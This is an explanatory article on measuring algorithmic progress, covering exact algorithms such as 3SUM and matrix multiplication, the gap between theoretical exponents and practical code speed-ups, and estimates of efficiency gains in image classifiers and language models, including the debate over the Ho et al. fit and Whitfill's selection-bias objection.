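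The survey counts only algorithms that give exact answers, so it also leaves out progress on approximate ones. Approximate answers are often good enough. For example, a delivery company with 1,000 stops would accept a route within 1% of the shortest. Sherry and Thompson suggest that work on approximate methods may have drawn researchers away from exact ones, or that researchers turned to approximation because exact methods had stopped improving. Either way, some of the slowdown since the 1970s may only reflect a shift of progress to approximate methods.

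A yearly rate also makes algorithmic progress look much steadier than it is. The average family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. Each year, a problem with an *n*³ algorithm had a 1.55% chance of getting an *n*² one, which implies an average wait of about 65 years. The trillion-fold gain for maximum subarray averages out to 93% a year, but all of it came within five years, and the complexity has not improved since 1982.

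How the problems are grouped into families seems to matter much less. The earlier draft had 128 families instead of 113, and the shares that beat hardware (17%, 30% and 45%) were almost the same as in the final version.

### The 3SUM result of 2026

A major discovery in algorithms can save almost no work. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then, for each number, searches inward from both ends for two others that complete the sum. This takes about *n*² steps. Over decades, researchers improved on it only by powers of log *n*, and many came to assume that the exponent of 2 could not be lowered. They used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

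In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a 3SUM algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, with an exponent of 1.9992. It converts 3SUM into a question about the product of two long, thin matrices in which only some of the entries matter. It then multiplies the matrices by a known method, omitting the operations that only the other entries need. The same idea reduces the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

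The speed-up factor for 3SUM is *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is 1.017, a saving of less than 2%, even if the new algorithm's constant factor is no larger than the old one's. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The older improvements by powers of log *n* save far more at realistic sizes. For a billion numbers, log₂ *n* is about 30, so dividing the work by log *n* just once cuts it by a factor of about 30, ignoring constants. The new algorithm becomes faster than such a method only when *n* has more than 5,000 digits. The 2026 algorithm counts as an improvement by Sherry and Thompson's rule, but under their formula it would be slower than the best earlier methods for a billion numbers.

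The discovery matters because it refuted an assumption that much of the theory of hard problems relied on. It also led to faster algorithms for many related problems at once, because researchers already knew how to convert one problem into another.

### Matrix multiplication from 3 to 9/4

Matrix multiplication is the clearest case of theoretical progress diverging from practical progress. The textbook method computes the entry in row *i* and column *j* of a product by multiplying row *i* of the first matrix by column *j* of the second, number by number, and adding the results. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the product has *n*² entries and each takes *n* multiplications, for a total of *n*³. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because writing down the answer takes *n*² steps.

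In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 3 was too high. The textbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices, and he found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and the second has rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*), his products are:

- P1 = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- P2 = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- P3 = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- P4 = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- P5 = (*a* + *b*)*h*
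- P6 = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- P7 = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

Adding and subtracting these products gives all four entries of the answer. For example, the top-right entry is *af* + *bh*, and P3 + P5 = (*af* − *ah*) + (*ah* + *bh*) = *af* + *bh*.

Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. A program can split a big matrix into four blocks, multiply them with seven block products, and compute each of those products the same way. Doubling *n* then requires 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8, so the exponent is log₂ 7, or about 2.81. With 1,024 rows, splitting ten times reduces the multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

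Later researchers looked for larger identities with bigger savings. The last column below shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows if constant factors didn't matter.

| Year | Exponent | Speed-up over the textbook method, on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1 |
| 1969 (Strassen) | 2.807 | 6 |
| 1990 (Coppersmith and Winograd) | 2.3755 | 315 |
| 2020 | 2.3729 | 323 |
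| 2024 | 2.3713 | 327 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1,000 |

From 1990 to 2024, improvements to the exponent reduced the work on matrices of this size by about 4%. Many researchers still expected the true value to be 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine (2021).

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's results, notes that the proof shows fast algorithms exist but doesn't construct any. Pass (2026) then constructed them in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. His algorithms resemble Strassen's but start from much larger blocks. An identity that multiplied two 16-by-16 matrices with 512 products instead of the usual 4,096 would have an exponent of exactly 9/4, because 16^(9/4) is 512. The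 exponents of Pass's identities get arbitrarily close to 9/4, but only with enormous blocks. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the bound to every number system in which the four basic operations of arithmetic work.

On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A faster method could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a proven minimum, which is a contradiction. The proof also shows that, for every *n*, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. With 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, compared with the textbook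 method's trillion.

A proof like this limits how far algorithms can improve. Better methods may still have smaller constants, but by Sherry and Thompson's measure this family has almost no room left to improve. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method from the 1960s for splitting a signal into its frequencies, has met a similar limit. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved the same day that the number of basic operations needed grows roughly as *n* times the square root of log *n*, instead of *n* log *n*. For a million samples, that would in theory reduce the number of operations by a factor of about 4.5.

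### The methods people use

None of this has changed how computers multiply matrices in practice. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are too large for it ever to be useful on a real problem. The same was true of the earlier records. Sherry and Thompson knew of no program that used the 1990 algorithm or its successors, and Quanta Magazine (2022) described such methods as "of purely theoretical interest".

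Most software uses the textbook method, arranged to suit the processor. The main alternative is Strassen's method, usually with only a few rounds of splitting. One round saves very little on small matrices. For 16-by-16 matrices, the textbook method takes 7,936 multiplications and additions. One round of Strassen takes seven 8-by-8 products at 960 operations each, plus 18 additions of 8-by-8 blocks at 64 operations each, for a total of 7,872, which is less than 1% fewer.

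Ordinary processors lose that saving immediately because they have to store and fetch the extra intermediate matrices. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists earlier CPU and GPU programs that beat the textbook method only above a certain matrix size, which ranged from 896 to 20,000 rows. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a GPU version that works with up to four rounds of splitting.

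Sherry and Thompson's method misleads most for matrix multiplication. For a matrix with a billion entries, or about 31,600 rows, their formula gives a speed-up of about 660 over the textbook method when applied to the 2020 exponent. If Strassen's method is faster than the textbook method down to about 1,000 rows, a program can apply it recursively five times, halving the number of rows each time, for a total speed-up of at most (8/7)⁵, or about 2.

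### Rewriting one slow program

Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 paper in *Science*, that changes to the code can make much more difference than a lower exponent. They took a simple program that multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows each and made it tens of thousands of times faster without switching to an algorithm with a lower exponent.

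*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), the opening lecture of MIT's course on performance engineering, includes the same exercise. Schardl (2023) gives the running times from a later version of the course, and the speed-ups below follow from those times.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
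| C with the loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimization | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Automatic vectorization | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The total speed-up is 53,292, about as much as SPECint rose between 1978 and 2017. (The course slides give 1.4 for divide and conquer, but the running times imply 2.3, and only 2.3 is consistent with the total.)

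Python is slow because an interpreter decodes each instruction every time the program reaches it. Java's runtime translates much of a program into machine instructions while the program runs, and a C compiler translates all of it beforehand. Optimization settings make the C compiler do more work to produce faster instructions.

Changing the order of the loops doesn't change the arithmetic, only the order in which the program reads memory. The processor fetches 64 bytes at a time, enough for eight numbers. A program that reads along a row uses all eight, but one that reads down a column may use only one before it needs another fetch.

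Parallel loops divide the work among the machine's 18 cores. Divide and conquer splits the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the fast caches. Finally, the compiler can insert some vector instructions, which each work on several numbers at once. Choosing these instructions by hand nearly doubles the speed again.

The final program is slightly faster than Intel's professional library, which takes 0.41 seconds according to FastCode (2024). It reaches about 42% of the machine's peak arithmetic rate, so further changes of this kind could make it at most 2.4 times faster.

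By comparison, two rounds of Strassen's method would speed up multiplication of matrices this size by a factor of at most 1.3. Even an algorithm with an exponent of 9/4 and no extra constant would speed it up by a factor of only 512. But the Python program is an extremely weak baseline, since anyone multiplying large matrices in Python calls a library like Intel's. The experiment is good evidence of how much speed careless code can waste, but it doesn't reliably measure how much software has improved over time.

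### Algorithm, code or chip

Measured in seconds on a fixed machine, the whole 53,292-fold speedup is software progress. None of it is progress if that means fewer operations, because every version performs the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, and the complexity stays at *n*³. Still, most people would call divide and conquer a different algorithm, even though it only saves trips to memory.

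Part of the speedup also comes from the chip. UC Riverside's notes on the exercise describe a server with two nine-core processors, each core able to do several operations at once. Parallel loops and both kinds of vectorization together multiply the speed by about 59, and none of that gain would be possible on a processor with one core and no vector instructions. The remaining steps give a factor of about 900, but even the reordered loops and the small blocks help mainly because the processor has caches.

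Benchmarks can also count gains from an old algorithm as hardware progress. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* presents circuits designed for Strassen's method that come closer to its theoretical saving than programs on ordinary processors do. If a company sold a chip like this that multiplied matrices 10% faster than a conventional chip of the same size, a benchmark would record the difference as better hardware, although the saving comes from an algorithm published in 1969.

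## Image classifiers and language models up to 2023

A neural network learns from examples and then gets some share of new cases right, rather than reaching an exact answer. Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms by their step counts, but no formula gives the number of training steps a network will need. Researchers instead measure the training compute needed to match an earlier model's score.

Record scores would be simpler to track but harder to interpret, because equal gains in accuracy can remove very different shares of the errors. Going from 89% to 94% removes less than half of them, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes almost all. A new record may also come solely from a bigger training run, with no improvement in methods.

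The main studies of this kind cover models from 2012 to 2023. Those models are obsolete, but people still quote the rates of progress.

### Retraining classifiers to match AlexNet

The image classifier AlexNet set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. It learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI trained their own copy of AlexNet, which put the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They then trained about fifteen later classifiers from open-source code, mostly with the suggested settings, and recorded when in training each first matched that accuracy.

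The training compute is the FLOP needed to classify one image, multiplied by the number of images, the number of passes through them, and 3. The factor of 3 is needed because each training step also works backward through the network to calculate how to adjust it, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the classification. For AlexNet, this gives 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90 × 3, or 266 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

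| Model | Passes through the images | Billion FLOP per image | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

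(The paper labels the compute column in teraflop/s-days, but its numbers only follow from the inputs if the unit is 10¹⁵ FLOP. The ratios are the same either way.)

The gains came partly from learning more per image and partly from doing less arithmetic on each one. GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but needed only 8 passes through the training images. ShuffleNet needed more passes than GoogLeNet but did a fourteenth as much arithmetic per image, mainly because it leaves out many connections between units.

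The table lists only the models that needed the least compute up to their time to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Many others saved no compute at this level of accuracy. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more than AlexNet, although its final accuracy was higher.

A 44-fold gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2019 is a doubling about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown compared it with an 11-fold gain from hardware, which they called the original Moore's Law, but that is a doubling every two years, the rate in Moore's 1975 version. His 1965 version, a doubling every year, would have given a 128-fold gain, more than the gain from algorithms. Ordinary processors only about doubled in speed over those years, as measured by SPECint.

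### How firm the 44-fold figure is

Small decisions about training had large effects on the measured gain from better algorithms. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through its training data, and the last 28 added 0.3 percentage points. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, a doubling about every 18 months.

The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, mattered even more. The standard recipe cuts it tenfold after 30 passes through the training data, and accuracy jumps immediately afterward. Many models therefore matched AlexNet on exactly the 31st pass, regardless of their merits. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual one for every model except AlexNet. This change often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

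Using a smoother schedule for the later models may have biased the comparison in their favor, since it might have helped AlexNet too. But AlexNet's designers had tuned it for exactly this level of accuracy, while the later models aimed higher and reached this level early in training. Tuning them for the lower target could only have reduced the compute they needed to reach it.

Efficiency improved at nearly the same rate for a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 classifier. Four years later, EfficientNet matched it with a tenth of the compute, and Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time at 17 months. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of training to this level far faster, from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year. Part of that 184-fold saving came from cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip, neither of which changes the number of FLOP needed.

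Algorithms for other tasks improved faster, but the evidence is thinner. For English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown compared a 2014 model trained with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the transformer, a 2017 network design used in nearly all later language models. The transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and matched the older model a fifth of the way through. This is a 61-fold gain in efficiency in three years, or a doubling every six months, but the estimate comes from only one pair of models.

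These figures leave out the progress that first made a score possible. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, just as nobody knows how long the solvers of 2001 would have taken on the problems they never finished. Hernandez and Brown reasonably suspected that this missing part could be a factor of 100 or more, but they had not measured it.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also combines its result with the growth of the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in those runs grew 300,000-fold, while better algorithms let each FLOP accomplish 25 times as much, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Moore's Law, with a doubling every two years, would account for only a factor of 8 in the 300,000. The remaining factor of 37,500 came from developers buying more chips and learning to use them together.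 Algorithms therefore improved faster than Moore's Law over those six years, but buying and combining more chips contributed far more than either.

### A statistical model for image classifiers

Retraining old models is laborious, and the result applies only to the chosen score. Erdil and Besiroglu instead collected the published accuracies of more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers, estimated the compute behind each, and fitted one equation to all of them. In the equation, accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term. Each term rises with the amount of compute or data used and with the year of publication. A logistic function keeps both terms between 0 and 1.

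Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate of progress by comparing the effect of publication year with the effect of compute. In their fitted equation, publishing a year later improved the compute term as much as using 2.8 times the compute. They then refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and got an average doubling time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. At the slow end of that interval, algorithms improved slightly more slowly than Moore's Law with a two-year doubling time.

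They gave two reasons why their rate is faster than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. They calculated how the halving time changes with the target, here using the stricter top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess:

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time of the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
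| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%. The last row is close to the best score anyone had reached without extra training data. Early methods might not reach that score with any amount of compute, so almost any rate is possible, and the 0.7-month figure reflects the equation more than the history of the field. Between 60% and 80%, the halving time hardly changes, which agrees with what Hernandez and Brown found when they switched to the harder target.

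The other reason, that retrained models miss gains from faster software libraries, is less convincing. A faster library performs the same number of operations in less time, and most of the study's compute estimates are counts of operations.

Erdil and Besiroglu divided the improvement between pairs of models using Shapley values, which average over the order of upgrades. They attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement to algorithms, depending on the pair, roughly 30% to 55% to compute, and the rest to more data. The algorithms' share was 65% between AlexNet and ResNet-50 but 25% between two later models, as developers began to spend heavily on larger training runs.

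An equation like this treats progress as a multiplier on compute that is the same for large and small models. Erdil and Besiroglu knew of a counterexample from Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla. He had rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and used modern training methods to cut its errors by more than half without changing its size. But a tiny version of a modern transformer that used the same compute did poorly.

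### The equation for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls this the canonical paper on the subject but estimates much faster progress for models released since 2023.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Papers often report the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If *p* is always 25%, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

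Ho and his co-authors gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 of the models they had all the equation's inputs: the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the amount of training text.

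They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow with time:

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N* × *e*^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)))^α + *B*/(*D* × *e*^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)))^β

- *L* is the loss.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no one can predict text perfectly.
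- *N* is the number of parameters. The second term is the loss due to the model being too small, and α sets how quickly that loss shrinks as the model grows.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The third term is the loss due to having too little of it, and β sets how quickly that loss shrinks.
- *A* and *B* are constants, which differ between the three collections of text.
- *Y* is the publication date and *Y*₀ a reference year.
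- *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of algorithmic progress for parameters and for data.

The two products in brackets are the effective parameters and the effective data. If *b* is 0.9, a billion tokens train a model as well in one year as *e*^0.9 billion, or about 2.5 billion, would have the year before.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute is roughly 6*ND*, and effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b*. The fitted coefficients imply that *a* is about 0.06 and *b* is about 0.9, for a sum of 0.96. Effective compute therefore doubles every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or just under 9 months.

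The published figure is the median over resamples of the data, 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7 times a year. Ho's team had tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months. (The preferred version leaves out *E*, which the data could not pin down. Putting it back made little difference to the doubling time.)

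### What the fit can and cannot separate

Judging by the fitted numbers, nearly all of the progress seems to have come from using data better, whereas for image classifiers most of it came from using compute better. But neither *a* nor *b* is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one was high in a resample, the other was low, and only their sum was reasonably stable.

Better data also counts as better use of data, because the equation includes the number of tokens but not their quality. A team that trained on well-edited text would therefore seem to have a better algorithm. Longer context had a similar effect, because a model predicts the next token more easily when it can use more of the preceding text. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer context was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all the measured algorithmic progress.

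Ho and colleagues also made a simpler check by comparing the training compute of a known earlier model with that of later models that reached the same loss. The doubling times were 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months for three reference models. Their revised paper, published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, kept only two such comparisons, which gave 11.7 and 16.6 months. The method is noisy because few models are close enough in loss to compare, but both of the later doubling times are longer than the 6.1 months from the revised paper's preferred equation.

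The transformer was the largest single advance the team identified. They added a term that lets transformers have a lower loss than other networks of the same size and date, and found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At 8.4 months per doubling, a factor of 7.2 is about two years of progress. Another advance was the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a short summary of the paper, estimates that this discovery was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress.

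### The 22,000-fold figure

The paper's most quoted figure is a 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms. It is an extrapolation over the nine years from 2014, the date of the earliest model with known training compute, to 2023. Later writers have applied the figure to other periods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for example, applies it to the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. The 2025 paper's own experiments on small models found much smaller gains.

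| Period | Doubling time implied by a 22,000-fold gain | Gain at one doubling every 8.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 7.5 months | 7,400 |
| 10 years | 8.3 months | 20,000 |
| 11 years | 9.2 months | 54,000 |

The paper's headline rate, applied over its nine-year period, therefore gives only a third of the 22,000-fold gain. A doubling time of 7.5 months, the median across all versions of the equation in the NeurIPS paper, gives the full amount. Small changes in the rate or the period make this much difference because the gain compounds over a dozen or more doublings.

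Ho's team noted that no two models in the data differ by a factor of 22,000, or even 10,000. They did not find this surprising, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with what was then an enormous amount of compute. They also warned that many recent methods may help small models little or not at all. The figure is therefore not evidence that someone could now match a large old model with 1/22,000 of its compute.

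### Why compute still contributed more

Over the same period, developers increased the compute in their training runs even faster. Ho and colleagues say it doubled about every six months and grew a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. But doubling every six months gives 262,000-fold growth in nine years and takes ten years to reach a million-fold. Over nine years, the gains are therefore 262,000-fold from compute and 7,400-fold from algorithms. Measured in doublings, compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute.

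The Shapley values also show that larger models and more training data account for most of the improvement in perplexity, between 60% and 95%, while algorithms account for 5% to 40%. The share from algorithms was largest in the early years, at about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, and a 2016 successor. It was only 5% between an early transformer of 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The share fell because spending on compute had accelerated, and Ho's team found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed after 2018.

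Compute contributed more than algorithms mainly because companies spent more on it, and less because chips improved. AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 37-fold from 2016 to 2025. If it rose as much from 2014 to 2023, better chips account for a factor of 37 in the 262,000-fold increase in compute, and bigger budgets account for the remaining factor of about 7,000.

### Whitfill's objection

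The equation assumes that on any given date every developer has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is hard to believe and could cause a large error, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after they know how good their methods are.

Suppose better-funded laboratories also have better methods. A laboratory that uses ten times the compute of its rivals will then outperform them by more than the compute alone can explain. The equation has no term for its better methods, so the fit exaggerates the effect of compute. Since compute also grew from year to year, the fit attributes too much of the improvement over time to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress.

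Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be too high, because compute can look less useful than it is. This can happen when a company with much better methods already has the leading product and sees no reason to pay for a huge training run, while a rival with worse methods buys more compute to catch up.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The simulation used the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho's collection and only the data term of the equation. The doubling times below use continuous compounding, as the equation does.

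| Correlation between better methods and more data | Estimated rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16.5% a year | 50 months |
| 0 (correct estimate) | 45% a year | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% a year | 9 months |

Methods that really doubled in efficiency every 18 months could produce about the result that Ho's team got. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes seriously, since they depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

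One piece of evidence suggests that Ho's fit overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that change only the amount of data give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho's fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so if 0.37 is right and nothing else changes, the fitted rate is about nine times too high. The doubling time would then be 6.3 years instead of 8.4 months, far slower than Moore's Law.

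Whitfill calls this a first pass, and it probably goes too far. About 80% of the models with known compute lie in a range where scaling laws with large and small exponents predict similar slopes, so Ho's data may not be enough to distinguish them. In earlier experiments, published in 2020, OpenAI also found that loss falls with compute about as slowly as in Ho's fit. There is therefore at least one good explanation for the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 that doesn't involve bias.

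Whitfill's own later estimate was also close to the original. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share most of their methods, so the comparison largely separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. They estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete instead of by loss.

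In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of Ho's study agreed that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The post also reports that Whitfill found an error in the study's code, which did not change the numbers very much. Its new estimate, from updated data, is 3 times a year with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times, which is equivalent to a doubling time of 7.6 months with a range of 2 to 20 months. The interval reflects the noise in the data but not the bias that Whitfill described.

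### Hardware over the same nine years

The table extends each rate to nine years, the period the 22,000-fold figure covers. The two figures for AI chips marked 2016–2025 come from comparing Nvidia's P100 with its GB300.

| Measure | Gain in nine years |
|---|---|
| Algorithms, 3 times a year | 20,000 |
| Algorithms, doubling every 8.4 months | 7,400 |
| Algorithms, slow end of the 2024 interval (14.3 months) | 190 |
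| Algorithms, slow end of the newer interval (1.5 times a year) | 38 |
| Algorithms, if the 2024 rate is nine times too fast | 2.7 |
| AI chips, performance (2016–2025) | 200 |
| AI chips, performance per dollar (2016–2025) | 37 |
| Moore's Law, 1975 version | 23 |
| AI chips, 16-bit operations per second | 16 |
| Ordinary processors, SPECint | 2.2 |

The fast end of the newer interval, 64 times a year, would compound to about 2 × 10¹⁶, which nobody should believe.

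Algorithmic reductions in the cost of reaching a given loss should be compared with gains in hardware performance per dollar. On the central estimates, algorithms reduced that cost at least 200 times as much as chips did. At the slow end of the newer interval, the two reduced it equally. Hardware clearly contributed more only if Whitfill's ninefold correction is close to right.

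## Experiments comparing old and new language-model designs

Ho and colleagues inferred the pace of progress from published results, so their estimate depends on assumptions about how laboratories chose their models. Training old and new designs on the same text avoids that problem. Hans Gundlach of MIT and his colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026). At the scale they tested, they could explain very little of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated. They concluded that much of the rest appears only with far more compute.

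### LSTMs and Transformers

The old design in these experiments is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of language model before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each one. It can use information from the start of a paragraph only if that information remains in the memory through every later update.

A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available. To predict the next one, it scores how relevant each earlier token is and draws mostly on those with high scores, a mechanism called attention. After "The keys to the old cabinet", it can draw directly on "keys" to predict "are" rather than "is".

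A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. Transformers therefore make much better use of GPUs, but a comparison in FLOP doesn't measure this advantage.

### A gain that depends on compute

Most studies give the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a single number, but Gundlach's team treats it as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). If the old method reaches some loss with *C* FLOP, the new one reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP.

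When *f*(*C*) is 2 at every scale, a student and a large company both save half their compute. When an improvement is scale-dependent, *f*(*C*) grows with *C*. For example, it might be 2 for the student at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 20 for the company at 10²² FLOP (invented numbers), so the student still saves half while the company saves 95%.

### Removing one component at a time

The team first tested changes that developers had made to the Transformer's parts and training. It replaced one component at a time in a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and recorded how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every altered model could reach.

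| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
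| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains overstates their combined effect. The team built an older-style Transformer by reversing every change in the table except AdamW. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the older one. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The switch from the LSTM to the older Transformer therefore accounts for a factor of about 6, and the later changes for the remaining 1.33.

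Gundlach and colleagues suggest that putting one old part into a modern network may do more harm than the part did in its original setting. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine.

The size of this effect is uncertain, though. The measured figures come from lines fitted to many runs. For the changes since the first Transformers, those lines give 1.33, but individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to the 3.55 expected from multiplication.

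The team took three further improvements from other people's work. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token, which the team credits with a factor of 2. Better training data might add a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens might add a factor of 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is 290 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

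### How loss falls as compute grows

The next experiments tested whether the gains grow with scale. The team trained LSTMs and both kinds of Transformer on the same collection of web text, at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 30 million. It tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a line to the best loss at each level of compute, using runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The fitted curve for loss is *L* = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−α), where *C* is compute. No model can get below a loss of 1.9 on this text. The loss above 1.9 is reducible, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The last column below follows from α, since halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute.

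| Design | α | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Older Transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the changes since 2017 save roughly the same share of compute at any scale. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent hardly changed the slope either.

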